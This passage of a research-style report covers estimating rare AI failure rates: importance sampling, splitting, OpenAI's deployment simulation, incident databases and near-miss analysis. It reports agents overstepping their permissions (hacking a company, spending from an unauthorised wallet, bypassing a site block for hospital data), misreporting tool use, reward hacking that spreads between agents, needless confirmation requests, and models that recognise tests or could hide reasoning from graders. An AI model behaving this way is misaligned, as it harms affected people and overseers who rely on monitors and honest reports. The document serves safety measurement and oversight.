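Angell and colleagues used a more efficient way to measure elicitation probabilities to test how stable they are under rewording. They had another model reword 309 of the harmful requests 25 times each, keeping the meaning and adding no tricks. The probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. In one example, Phi-4's rose from about 1 in a million for the original wording to 19 per cent for the worst rewording. Estimates as low as 1 in a million are hard to verify, but direct sampling confirmed that the wordings with the highest estimates quickly produced harmful answers.

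One wording therefore does not reliably show how a model handles a request, so a safety test needs many wordings of each request. If F is the share of queries with an elicitation probability at or below some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new queries is above it is 1 − Fⁿ. For example, if one query in 1,000 is above the threshold, the chance that at least one of 2,000 new queries is above it is 86 per cent.

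Angell and colleagues estimated F from 30 per cent of their reworded queries and accurately predicted the worst-case risk in the other 70 per cent. This was an easy test because they split the rewordings at random, so nearly every request had some in both groups. Holding back all the rewordings of some requests would have tested whether the method works for new requests.

### One-in-a-billion events

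Yang and colleagues extended importance sampling to much rarer events. They trained a copy of the model to produce the event more often, with a penalty that kept the copy's probabilities close to the original's. The training requires only a signal that tends to rise as the event becomes more likely, such as the probability of a particular word, so it can be done without examples of the event.

Most of their events were the appearance of a given token in a passage of 10 to 50 tokens. These events are unrelated to safety, but the team could find their true probabilities. At every position in an ordinary passage, the model assigns some probability to that token coming next. Adding up these probabilities until the token first appears, then averaging the totals over many passages, gives an accurate answer even if the token never appears.

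For events with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, the method needed over 800 times less computing than direct sampling on average, including the computing used to train the copy. Once the copy was trained, 95 per cent of estimates with 128 samples were typically within a factor of about 15 of the true probability, for events as rare as one in a billion.

Direct sampling took less compute for more common events. The table shows results for events in which three words had to appear in a fixed order.

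| Probability of the event | Cost of direct sampling relative to importance sampling |
| --- | --- |
| 2.6 in 1,000 | 0.02 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.4 |
| 3 in 100,000 | 1.4 |
| 6 in a million | 7.6 |
| 1.3 in a million | 35 |

The two methods are about equally efficient at a probability somewhere between 1 in 10,000 and 3 in 100,000. That point would differ for another model or accuracy target, but rarity can change which method is better even when the model, the event and the score stay the same.

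Uneven alteration is still a danger. Yang and colleagues warn that even when the weights in a sample are well behaved, there may be failures that the altered copy never produces. They could check their estimates because they had chosen events with known probabilities, but a developer worried about a real one-in-a-billion failure could not do the same.

### Splitting a rare event into likelier steps

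Multilevel splitting leaves the probabilities alone and breaks the event into stages. If a run must pass levels 1, 2 and so on up to K before it fails, then

P(failure) = P(level 1) × P(level 2, given level 1) × … × P(level K, given level K − 1)

A tester can estimate the probability of a rare failure by dividing the path to it into stages. At each stage, the tester drops the runs that don't get through, copies those that do and continues from there. Nine stages with a probability of 0.1 each give a failure probability of one in a billion. Ideally, estimating this to within 10 per cent would take about 8,100 runs per stage, or 73,000 in all, compared with 10¹¹ runs for direct sampling. The tester needs some way to tell how close an unfinished run is to failing.

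Liu and colleagues applied a version of the idea to partly written answers. At set checkpoints, their method groups answers that seem similarly likely to end in failure. It then copies answers from groups with few members and drops some from groups with many, so that rare beginnings that seem likely to lead to failure get more attempts. Each answer has a weight, which is divided equally among its copies. If an answer with a weight of 0.01 becomes ten copies, each gets a weight of 0.001. The estimate is the total weight of the answers that fail. It is unbiased however the answers are grouped, but poor grouping makes it imprecise.

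In one test, a small story-writing model had about a 1.2 in 100,000 chance of producing a toxic continuation. The two best versions grouped answers first by the model's internal activations and later by a toxicity score, and needed about half as many samples as direct sampling. Grouping by the toxicity score alone took more than twice as many samples as direct sampling, and random grouping took over five times as many. The twofold saving is far smaller than the saving in the ideal calculation, which suggests that the main difficulty is measuring closeness to failure. Even with the best version, the standard deviation of a single estimate was larger than the probability being estimated.

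The method did better on harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B. Its estimates were off by 14 to 26 per cent, compared with 31 to 129 per cent for the method of Angell and colleagues with the same number of samples. That comparison used only five runs per method, and the failures had probabilities between 0.25 and 3.8 per cent, high enough to study directly.

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, search for rare answers by revising complete ones. Their method cuts an answer at a random point, has the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result in a way that favours unusual answers. A later calculation corrects for this bias. They used the method to find unusually hard-to-read stories, and researchers can also use it to examine what rare answers have in common. When Yang and colleagues ran it on their own events, it estimated the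 more frequent ones accurately but found no instances of those rarer than about 1 in 100,000.

### Scoring an estimate of a tiny probability

Unlike outbreak forecasters, researchers in these experiments can rerun a model many times, so they can often measure an event's true probability and score the estimate against it. This advantage shrinks as events get rarer. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) took its reference values from 4.3 billion samples of very small models. For a one-in-a-billion event, that many samples would contain only about four occurrences, giving a relative standard error of 48 per cent.

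Ordinary scores work badly for very small probabilities. Squared error is almost useless, because an estimate of zero for a one-in-a-million failure gets a penalty of only 10⁻¹². Measuring error in orders of magnitude gives the same estimate an infinite penalty, and some methods often return zero. Earlier researchers avoided infinite penalties by adjusting each method's estimates before scoring them, but the adjustment used the true probabilities, which nobody knows in practice.

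Parulekar and Liu propose a loss that stays finite. For a true probability p and an estimate e, it is

L = p^(α−2) × ∫ (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = p to t = e

The small number ε keeps the loss finite when e is zero, and the factor in front makes the penalty for a tenfold error about the same at any rarity. α sets the penalty for underestimates. At 1.5, the loss penalizes a tenfold overestimate and a tenfold underestimate almost equally, and above 1.5 it penalizes the underestimate more. The loss is proper at any setting. The table gives the penalties for a one-in-a-million event, using the values of ε from the paper's main comparison.

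| Setting | Tenfold overestimate | Tenfold underestimate | Estimate of zero |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| α = 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 | About 1,070 |
| α = 2 | 1.4 | 6.7 | About 3 million |

The penalty for an estimate of zero is finite but can still dominate an average. With α at 1.5, it equals the combined penalty for about 360 tenfold errors. That ratio depends on ε, much as log scores for near-zero case counts depend on the number added before taking the logarithm. Parulekar and Liu report that their rankings held when they varied ε over four orders of magnitude.

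They used the loss to compare their own splitting method, which searches among a model's internal activations, with an older method that recombines parts of those activations as if they were independent. The older method tends to overestimate. The splitting method is closer on average, but its errors vary more from one event to the next. With α at 1.5, the splitting method had a lower loss on two of the three models and roughly tied on the third. With α at 2, the older method had a lower loss because it rarely incurred the heavy penalty for underestimates.

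The best estimator therefore depends on how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate, and a tester should decide that before seeing the results. But in the second ranking, a method scores better for making a consistent error. A proper loss guarantees only that the true value scores better than any wrong estimate, not how two wrong estimates should rank. It may be better to use the more accurate method and add an explicit safety margin. The evidence is also narrow, since the models had only one, two or four layers and each event was a single token being the model's top choice.

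Yang and colleagues instead used the size of error, in orders of magnitude, that 95 per cent of repeated estimates stay within. They avoided average squared relative error because a few extreme results can dominate the average. An estimate 100 times too high has a squared relative error of 9,801, while an underestimate can't have one above 1. An estimate of zero has an infinite error under their measure, but one or two zeros in 100 runs would not affect the 95 per cent figure.

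### Failures outside the test

Every method here needs a rule for deciding which answers count as failures, so none can estimate the rate of a failure that nobody has specified. Liu and colleagues tested a mild form of this problem by widening the definition of a toxic story after they had collected their samples, which raised the true probability from 4.4 to 29 in 100,000. Estimates that reused samples from altered distributions were about 60 per cent too low, because those distributions made stories that met the old definition more likely. The best versions of the splitting method were within about 2 per cent of the true value, because their samples still came from the original model. Keeping such samples would help a developer who later thinks of a new kind of failure. Angell and colleagues add that a sufficiently capable misaligned model might behave harmfully in ways its judge does not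 detect.

An estimate based on existing queries can also be far too low if people start using the model in new ways. Suppose tests correctly put the failure rate at one in a billion for existing queries. After release, one query in 1,000 comes from a new kind of use in which the model fails once in 1,000 times. The overall failure rate is then about one in a million, a thousand times the estimate, and sampling more of the old queries would never reveal the increase. Australia's forecasts for states with no cases had a similar limitation because they left out new arrivals. People who want harmful answers will also change their queries when their first attempts fail, which Jones and colleagues did not model. Developers can keep test queries closer to real use by drawing them from recent conversations, as deployment simulation does, but a new use has no past conversations to draw on.

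Long chains of agent actions are the hardest case. Yang and colleagues had agent failures in mind, such as deleting important data, but their passages had at most 50 tokens. Importance sampling weights each answer by a product of one ratio per token. If each ratio is off by 5 per cent in the same direction, the weight is off by a factor of 11 after 50 tokens and about 10²¹ after 1,000. Angell and colleagues tested only single queries, on models that do not reason before answering. They explain how to extend their method to conversations, but the extension would need a simulated user and another ratio for every turn.

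Splitting avoids these ratios, but it requires restarting many times from the same half-finished run. That is easy with text and possible in a sealed test environment, but not once the agent has done something that can't be undone, such as emailing a real person.

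## AI failure forecasts checked after release, and the incident record

Most experiments on rare AI failures compare a forecast with further answers that the researchers generated themselves. In 2026 OpenAI reported a more demanding check, in which it forecast how often new models would misbehave in public use and then measured how often they did.

### Deployment simulation

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes deployment simulation, which estimates a new model's failure rates before release by having it answer real past conversations. The team takes a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, cuts each one off after a user's message and has the new model write the next answer. A second language model, the grader, checks each answer for a list of known failures, and the share it flags is the forecast. An automated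 audit also searches the answers for new kinds of failure. After release, the team runs the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compares the observed rates with the forecasts.

The team used about 1.3 million conversations from four models, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. All came from users who let OpenAI use their chats to improve its models. They excluded business accounts and conversations with attached files. They tracked 20 categories of failure. Eleven cover forbidden or harmful content, such as harassment, and nine cover behaviour such as inventing facts or misstating the results of a web search.

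The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts before release, then improved its software and registered new ones on 20 April 2026, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes, so nobody could have adjusted the forecasts to fit the results. The new forecasts came too late to inform the decision to release the model.

### How good the forecasts were

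For nine of the content categories, the team could compare the simulation with one of OpenAI's usual tests, a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Over three releases, these categories had 27 changes in failure rate, 13 of them at least 1.5-fold. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of those 13, and the difficult prompts 7. For the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right on 8 and the difficult prompts on 9, so neither did much better than guessing.

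The simulation also gave useful estimates of failure rates. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, equivalent to forecasting 15 failures per 100,000 answers when the real rate was 10.

A harder baseline to beat is the assumption that a new model will fail as often as the last one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation came closer to the real rate than this baseline did in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). It came closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose real rate changed at least 1.5-fold.

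That last result is partly an example of the forecaster's dilemma. Assuming no change is bound to look bad in categories chosen because they changed, and nobody knows before release which ones will change. Grouping the categories by what the simulation predicted is fairer. In eight of them, the simulated rate differed from GPT-5.2's real rate by a factor of at least 1.5.

| Failures per 100,000 answers | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, simulated | GPT-5.4, real | Closer forecast |
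| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | Simulation |
| Remarks that it is being tested | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 | Simulation |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | Simulation |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | Simulation |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | No change |
| Claims of real-world experience | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 | No change |
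| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | No change |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | No change |

The simulation was the more accurate method in four of the eight categories and the less accurate in the other four. Eight categories are too few for a firm conclusion, but in all four where it was less accurate, it underestimated the real rate, which is the more dangerous error for a developer deciding whether to release a model. The worst underestimate was for calculator hacking, where the real rate was 21 times the forecast. In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something.

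The choice of score also affected the comparison. Williams and colleagues used a version of the logarithmic score and added half a case to every count to avoid infinite penalties. For a given proportional error, the expected penalty grows with the failure's frequency, so common failures contribute most to the average. Fabricated facts affected the comparison with the no-change assumption about 70 times as much as extremist content did, although the simulation underestimated extremist content by a factor of 3.5 and fabricated facts by only 2.5.

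Williams and colleagues also reported correcting two errors. They had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 268, which made the simulation look better than it was, and the difficult-prompts forecasts contained an error. After the corrections, the simulation beat those forecasts in 6 of 9 categories instead of 8. The p-value for that comparison is 0.047, but they say it should not count as confirmation because they made the corrections after seeing the results.

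### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation differs from the real product or because people talk to the new model differently. To separate the two, the team also simulated GPT-5.4 on its own real conversations. Any large gap between those simulated answers and the real ones had to come from the simulation. To measure the effect of changed use, the team compared GPT-5.4's simulated answers to old conversations with its simulated answers to new ones. That effect was at most about 2.5-fold, so the largest errors came mainly from the simulation. The team suspects it ran the model through different software from the live product's, and says it has since fixed this.

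That is encouraging, but the data for the two models were only a few months apart. Williams and colleagues say their results are not evidence that the method would work for a model that can do new kinds of tasks.

Chance contributes more to forecast error as failures get rarer. The team had about 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations, so a forecast of 1.7 per 100,000 is based on only about three simulated cases. Chance cannot explain the error for calculator hacking, because the real rate would have produced about 70 cases in a sample of that size.

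Comparing forecasts with outcomes cannot reveal failures that the grader misses both before and after release. If the grader detects only half of all fabricated facts in each period, the forecast may match the measured rate exactly while both are half the true rate. The grader relies on the model's written reasoning to detect some kinds of dishonesty, so it would miss more of them if future models wrote down less of their reasoning or learned to disguise it.

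A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. When the team asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.4 per cent of real ones and 5.1 per cent of simulated ones as tests, compared with 99 to 100 per cent of conversations from conventional tests. This is a strong reason to use real conversations, even where the forecasts need improvement.

Agents, which act through tools such as web browsers and code editors, are harder to simulate because letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the simulation is supposed to predict. For coding agents used inside OpenAI, the team had another language model invent the tools' replies. When that model had enough background information, such as a copy of the code, a model asked to tell the real sessions from the simulated ones did no better than chance. The paper uses this method to make forecasts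 for GPT-5.5 agents but does not compare them with later outcomes.

Outside researchers have no access to private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried forecasting from WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were within about a factor of three on average, but the errors were about 37 times as large for the six categories most relevant to agents as for the other categories.

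### The rule of three

Deployment simulation works only for failures that are common enough to appear in the sample. OpenAI puts the limit in its experiments at about 1 in 200,000 messages, and gives the example of a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. The chance that it appears at least once in a simulation of one million is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.095

So about nine times in ten, the developer would see nothing.

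The upper limit that a clean test sets on the failure rate, about 3/n for n trials, can be derived in a few lines. Suppose each of n independent trials has the same probability p of failure. The chance of no failures is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which a clean test would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × log(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, log(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

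p ≈ 3/n

By what statisticians call the rule of three, one million trials without a failure give an upper bound of three failures per million, or up to 3,000 in a billion uses. The true number could be zero, but the test can't show that. Lowering the bound to one failure per billion uses takes three billion trials without a failure.

The bound also assumes that the grader catches every failure and that the trials are independent. If the grader catches only a fraction a of failures, the bound rises to 3/(an), or six per million when a is one half and n is one million. If the million trials are 10,000 conversations, each run in 100 nearly identical versions, they may be little more informative than 10,000 independent trials, for which the bound is 3 in 10,000.

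### What software engineers found

Aircraft engineers faced this problem before language models existed. One common requirement for civil airliners was fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour of operation. By the rule of three, showing this through testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) examined testing and other kinds of evidence, including good engineering practice, and concluded that there was no way to establish such low failure rates for complex software.

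Finding and fixing faults does not remove the limit. In one command and control system, testers fixed each fault when it caused a failure. Total testing time was 22 times the expected time to the next failure after 40 failures, and 70 times after 130. The most frequent faults tend to show up first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves reliability less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Littlewood and Strigini add that a fix can introduce a new fault, so a clean record from before the fix does not fully apply afterwards. Retraining a language model can change its behaviour much more widely than correcting one line of code changes a program's.

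In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini said their basic message still held, but denied having set a fixed numerical limit. Faster computers had made very large simulated tests possible, so it mattered more whether the tests could be trusted. Calculator hacking is an example, because simulating ten times as many conversations with the same software would have made the estimate more precise but still wrong.

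Later researchers tried adding evidence from outside the test. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) summarises one such approach, conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the prior beliefs that evidence supports, such as confidence based on similar earlier systems, and assumes the worst about everything else.

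A simple case shows how much this can add. Suppose an assessor is 90 per cent sure that a system can never fail in a certain way, and has no idea of the failure rate if it can. After n clean trials, the chance that the next m uses are also clean is

(0.9 + 0.1(1 − p)^(n+m)) / (0.9 + 0.1(1 − p)^n)

Here p is the failure rate if the system can fail, and the assessor uses whichever value of p makes the result lowest. After a million clean trials, the chance of another million clean uses is at least 97 per cent. If the assessor had instead started by treating every failure rate from zero to one as equally likely, it would be only 50 per cent. For a billion further uses, however, the lower bound is only just above 90 per cent, and nearly all of that confidence comes from the prior belief rather than the test.

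A prior belief that a language model can never fail is difficult to defend, because even very strange answers usually have some tiny probability. An assessor could instead claim that the failure rate is below some very low figure, but would need evidence for that too.

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) relaxes the Bayesian approach's assumption of independent trials by adding a second unknown, the chance that a run fails if the previous one failed. Researchers on autonomous vehicles have also proposed releasing a system in stages, exposing few people while confidence is low and using each safe stage as evidence for a larger one. Staged release suits failures that a developer can survive and learn from, but it offers much less protection against failures that are catastrophic the first time they occur.

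### How incident databases count

Once a system is in use, its failures can also enter public records. An AI incident is a recorded event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm, but databases define the term differently. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions, and *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes how the main databases are built and adds a new one.

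| Database | What it counts | How entries arise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Incident Database | Alleged harm or near harm | Public reports, with reports of one event combined |
| OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | Harm, and events that could plausibly lead to it | News articles clustered by topic |
| AIAAIC Repository | Incidents and controversies | Manual selection from public sources |
| Agent Incident Registry | Agent failures, attacks and demonstrated weaknesses | Search of 17 kinds of source, with human review |

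These choices can change a count a great deal. The OECD monitor's entry *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026) describes a company reorganisation. Its machine-written explanation is that losing the team plausibly makes future harm more likely. Including the entry may be reasonable in a list of hazards, but anyone counting entries to measure how often AI systems fail would count a staffing decision as a failure.

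Even a consistent database mixes three quantities, as Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harm per use × share reported

Suppose use triples, harm per use halves, and the share of harm reported doubles. Recorded incidents then triple, even though each use is safer.

Their case study shows how unstable case counts can be. They searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm. For 2024 they found two matching entries, with one case each. For 2025 they found 12 entries, which a language model estimated to cover between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Six of the 12 entries concerned individual people, three reported safety tests, and three were broader accounts. One of the broader accounts was based on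 an OpenAI statement about its users, and a single company statement like this can add far more cases to the count than years of individual reports.

Mengesha and colleagues borrow from epidemiology to deal with this. An analyst first writes a precise question, then estimates the trends in use and harm separately. Comparing trends helps because a constant reporting bias cancels out, just as constant ascertainment has little effect on an estimate of R. If the evidence can't support even a rough estimate, the analyst should say so and give no answer.

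Kumar and colleagues are stricter and refuse to estimate failure rates at all. Their registry has 487 records, after they merged 115 duplicates, and 38 per cent of them involve real harm. That figure depends mostly on the mix of sources. Harm occurred in 179 of the 202 records of attacks and failures seen in real use, but in only 5 of the 285 records of researchers' demonstrations and reports of security weaknesses. If security researchers added more records, the share would fall even if agents became no safer.

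Sidhu and colleagues call incident analysis "nascent" in AI safety and say that existing work mainly generalises from incidents and explains their causes. Forecasting incidents is established practice in epidemiology, aviation, shipping and cybersecurity, but they list how to do it for AI as an open problem. This seems fair. A forecaster could probably predict next year's number of database entries by extending the trend, but that number depends on news coverage and AI use as much as on failure.

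### Nineteen cases from one company

OpenAI's disclosures show how quickly ascertainment can change. The company set up a public incident page after its agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. In September, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) reported the first six cases under the new disclosure framework. By 16 October the page listed 19 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). They dated from January to 6 October, but most had happened in May or June, and OpenAI had not discovered or disclosed them until months later. For example, OpenAI found out only in September that on 26 June a model had paid for something from a cryptocurrency wallet it had no permission to use.

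A chart of these cases by date would show a peak in early summer and then a fall. Agents may really have misbehaved less, since OpenAI says it has blocked models from the live internet during training and testing. But if discovery often takes two or three months, many cases from August and September would still have been missing in mid-October. Reporting delays misled Victoria's forecasters in this way in July 2020, making a growing outbreak look like a shrinking one. OpenAI has also extended its monitoring to all such training and testing, which should raise the count by finding a larger share of failures, while safer agents would lower it.

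The number of recorded incidents also depends on what companies choose to publish. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* describes agents that made over 15,000 edits to a German-language coding wiki. OpenAI had kept the case private because it seemed similar to ones the company had already shared. Someone counting incidents could record the case as one event or as thousands. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list compiled from public documents and company reports, includes 21 cases from Anthropic's recent safety reports and 3 from an OpenAI blog post. The list contains what each company chose to describe, so these counts don't show that Anthropic's agents fail seven times as often. Its compilers say they can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report.

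Mandatory reporting should make some of these counts more complete. Since 2026, California has required developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From 2027, New York's law uses the same definition. Sidhu and colleagues explain that the definition covers death or injury from a stolen or uncontrolled model, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that clearly raises catastrophic risk. The European Union requires reports of serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm.

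Most of OpenAI's 19 cases probably fall outside these duties. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Fortune (2026) that the American laws passed so far would not cover the agents' recent misbehaviour. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* finds a similar gap in the European code for general-purpose AI, because a wiki full of agents' posts does not fit cleanly into any of the code's categories. The state laws also do not require officials to publish the reports, so outside forecasters may never see them.

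The new reporting duties could still make a count of zero more informative for the gravest incidents. If developers detect and report a share *a* of these events, a year with no reports gives a 95 per cent upper bound of about 3/*a* on the expected number. The bound is 15 events if *a* is 20 per cent and just under 4 if it is 80 per cent. Recorded incidents may also rise in the first years simply because companies have begun to report them.

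### Learning from near misses

When serious accidents are too rare for their risk to be estimated by counting them, engineers can study events that could have led to one. Nuclear engineers call this precursor analysis. They start with an event that happened, such as a backup pump failing to start, and calculate the chance that it would have led to reactor core damage, given the safety systems that were still working. Adding up these chances over many years of operation gives an estimate of accident risk even if no accident has occurred.

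The same calculation is possible for AI agents. Suppose a company runs agents 10 million times. The agents attempt a forbidden action in 1 run in 10,000, access controls fail to stop 1 attempt in 100, and a monitoring system fails to stop 1 in 50 of the remaining attempts before they cause serious harm. The risk of serious harm is the product of these three rates, or 1 in 50 million runs. The company should expect about 1,000 attempts and 10 breaches of its access controls, with an 82 per cent chance of no serious harm.

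The company would learn little more from counting near misses alone than from the clean record. If the monitor stopped all ten breaches, its failure rate could still be as high as 26 per cent, and the upper bound on serious harm would be about 1 in 4 million runs. The rule of three gives about 1 in 3 million from the absence of serious harm alone. The company would learn more by testing the monitor separately. If it staged 1,000 breaches and the monitor missed 20, it could estimate the risk to within about 40 per cent. Multilevel splitting uses the same idea in simulations.

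This works only if staged breaches resemble real ones. An agent clever or persistent enough to get past access controls may also be harder for a monitor to catch. If the monitor missed half of the real breaches instead of 1 in 50, serious harm would be 25 times as likely. One of OpenAI's cases suggests several safeguards can fail together. An agent that OpenAI called "highly persistent" was trying to get hospital data from a government website. It got around the site's block and went ahead despite repeatedly questioning in its written reasoning whether this was ethical. The automated grader then marked some of its answers as correct.

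Investigators need detailed records to reconstruct such a chain. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, recommend that developers keep logs of an agent's actions, its written reasoning and details of the tools it used. Public databases lack most of this information. In aviation, investigators trace an accident from the pilot's error back through working conditions and supervision to the airline's practices, and formal systems collect reports of near misses as well as accidents. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI, and the European definition of a serious incident excludes near misses.

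Near-miss reports alone do not provide a rate. Kumar and colleagues note that NASA, which runs a voluntary reporting system for American aviation, says its reports can't show how often problems occur in total or whether they are becoming more common. Nuclear analysts can divide the number of reports by the total years reactors have run. To calculate a similar rate from OpenAI's 19 cases, an analyst would need to know how many agent runs the company had monitored and what share of failures it had caught.

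## Which parts of the epidemic distinction apply to AI failures

Researchers have built epidemic models of unsafe behaviour that passes from one AI agent to another. For AI failures that don't spread, nobody seems to have tested whether the comparison with elimination helps with forecasting, so the case for it depends on reasoning from what is already known about epidemics and AI failures.

### Failures common enough to count

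Wrong guesses on factual questions are the nearest AI equivalent of high prevalence. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark from an independent testing firm, measures how often a model guesses wrongly when it fails to give a correct answer:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

In autumn 2026, the rates of leading models ranged from 4 to 59 per cent. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives 4 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives 59 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

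The benchmark has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, so these measurements are precise. Carbon answered 58 per cent correctly and gave wrong answers to about 140 of the remaining 1,260 or so. The share of those remaining questions it got wrong therefore has a standard error of slightly under one percentage point.

The rate doesn't measure how often people receive invented facts in everyday use. The firm removed questions that had become too easy, and a model's rate also depends on its settings. Carbon's rate was 11 per cent at high reasoning effort and 4 per cent at medium. Still, there are enough wrong guesses to track over time and compare with a forecast.

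Common AI failures should be easier to forecast than a large epidemic, because errors don't compound. In an epidemic, a small error in R makes the forecast worse with each generation. But if a model guesses wrong 10 per cent more often than expected, the number of wrong guesses will also be about 10 per cent higher, however far ahead the forecast extends. This assumes that the model and its use stay the same.

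Nobody can count grave failures in this way. Forecasting them resembles forecasting COVID-19 under elimination in one important respect, because in both cases forecasters have almost no events to learn from.

### Failures that do not spread

The fade-out theory applies only when one case can cause others. A chatbot that invents a fact for one person is not normally more likely to invent one for someone else as a result. Each failure occurs independently at some low rate, like the arrival of an infected traveller who infects nobody. The calculations that New Zealand's modellers used for leaks from quarantine can therefore apply to these failures, but the fade-out formula can't.

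A virus can disappear from a country, and each week without cases makes it more likely that it has. A model's tendency to fail does not disappear in this way. A longer run without failures provides more evidence about the failure rate but does not lower it. By the rule of three, a million independent trials without a failure are compatible with a rate of 3 in a million, and at that rate the next million trials would have a 95 per cent chance of containing at least one failure.

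### Cheating that spreads between agents

The exception is behaviour that one agent picks up from another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, all with designs and predictions fixed in advance, involving about 20,000 agents. Reward hacking means getting a passing grade by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent had a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not finish the task.

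Seven per cent of agents working alone cheated. In teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, 94 per cent of agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted went on to cheat, compared with 4 per cent of those who had seen only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 34 per cent of agents who then saw one in the record still cheated.

The experiment most like an epidemic used networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, and no code was marked as accepted. Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that were always honest. In networks where the honest agents posted no warnings, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. Overall, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of agents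 without one.

Some of this cheating was not caused by contagion. About 21 of the 191 unplanted agents (11 per cent) cheated in that round, but the planted cheater had only six neighbours, so at least 15 agents must have cheated for another reason. Those 15 are about 8 per cent of the agents that had no cheating neighbour, so the overall 2 per cent probably includes conditions in which cheating was rarer. Vaid acknowledges that some agents cheated before any neighbour had, and a separate experiment suggests a reason. In that experiment, 14 per cent of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, but none did when the record was empty.

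Anyone who treated every instance of cheating as copied would overestimate how contagious cheating is. The simpler model of New Zealand's first wave overestimated transmission in the same way, by treating travellers' infections as if they had been caught locally.

The spread of cheating also depended on the task and the model. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule. The networks used only one OpenAI model, while Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in the smaller experiments. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. So a model's resistance to cheating in one setting is weak evidence that it will resist in another.

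Cheating can also start and spread without a planted cheater. The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes a Google DeepMind simulation in which 100 agents worked together on 71 open problems. After they had correctly solved 37, one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader. Over the next 27 minutes, the exploit spread through a shared library, and the agents used it to get the remaining 34 problems marked as solved.

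A shared library can pass one agent's idea to every other agent at once, so a few agents may cause nearly all the copying, which corresponds to a very small k in a branching process. No estimate of k for AI agents seems to exist, and without one the fade-out formula can't give a reliable probability, even for behaviour that does spread.

### Epidemic models of AI agents

Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, adapted a compartmental model to agents. An agent's working session is susceptible at first and exposed once it receives unsafe material from another session. It becomes infected if it acts on the material or passes it on, and recovered if it corrects itself or someone stops it. A session can also become infected spontaneously. In the simplest version,

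R₀ = d × q

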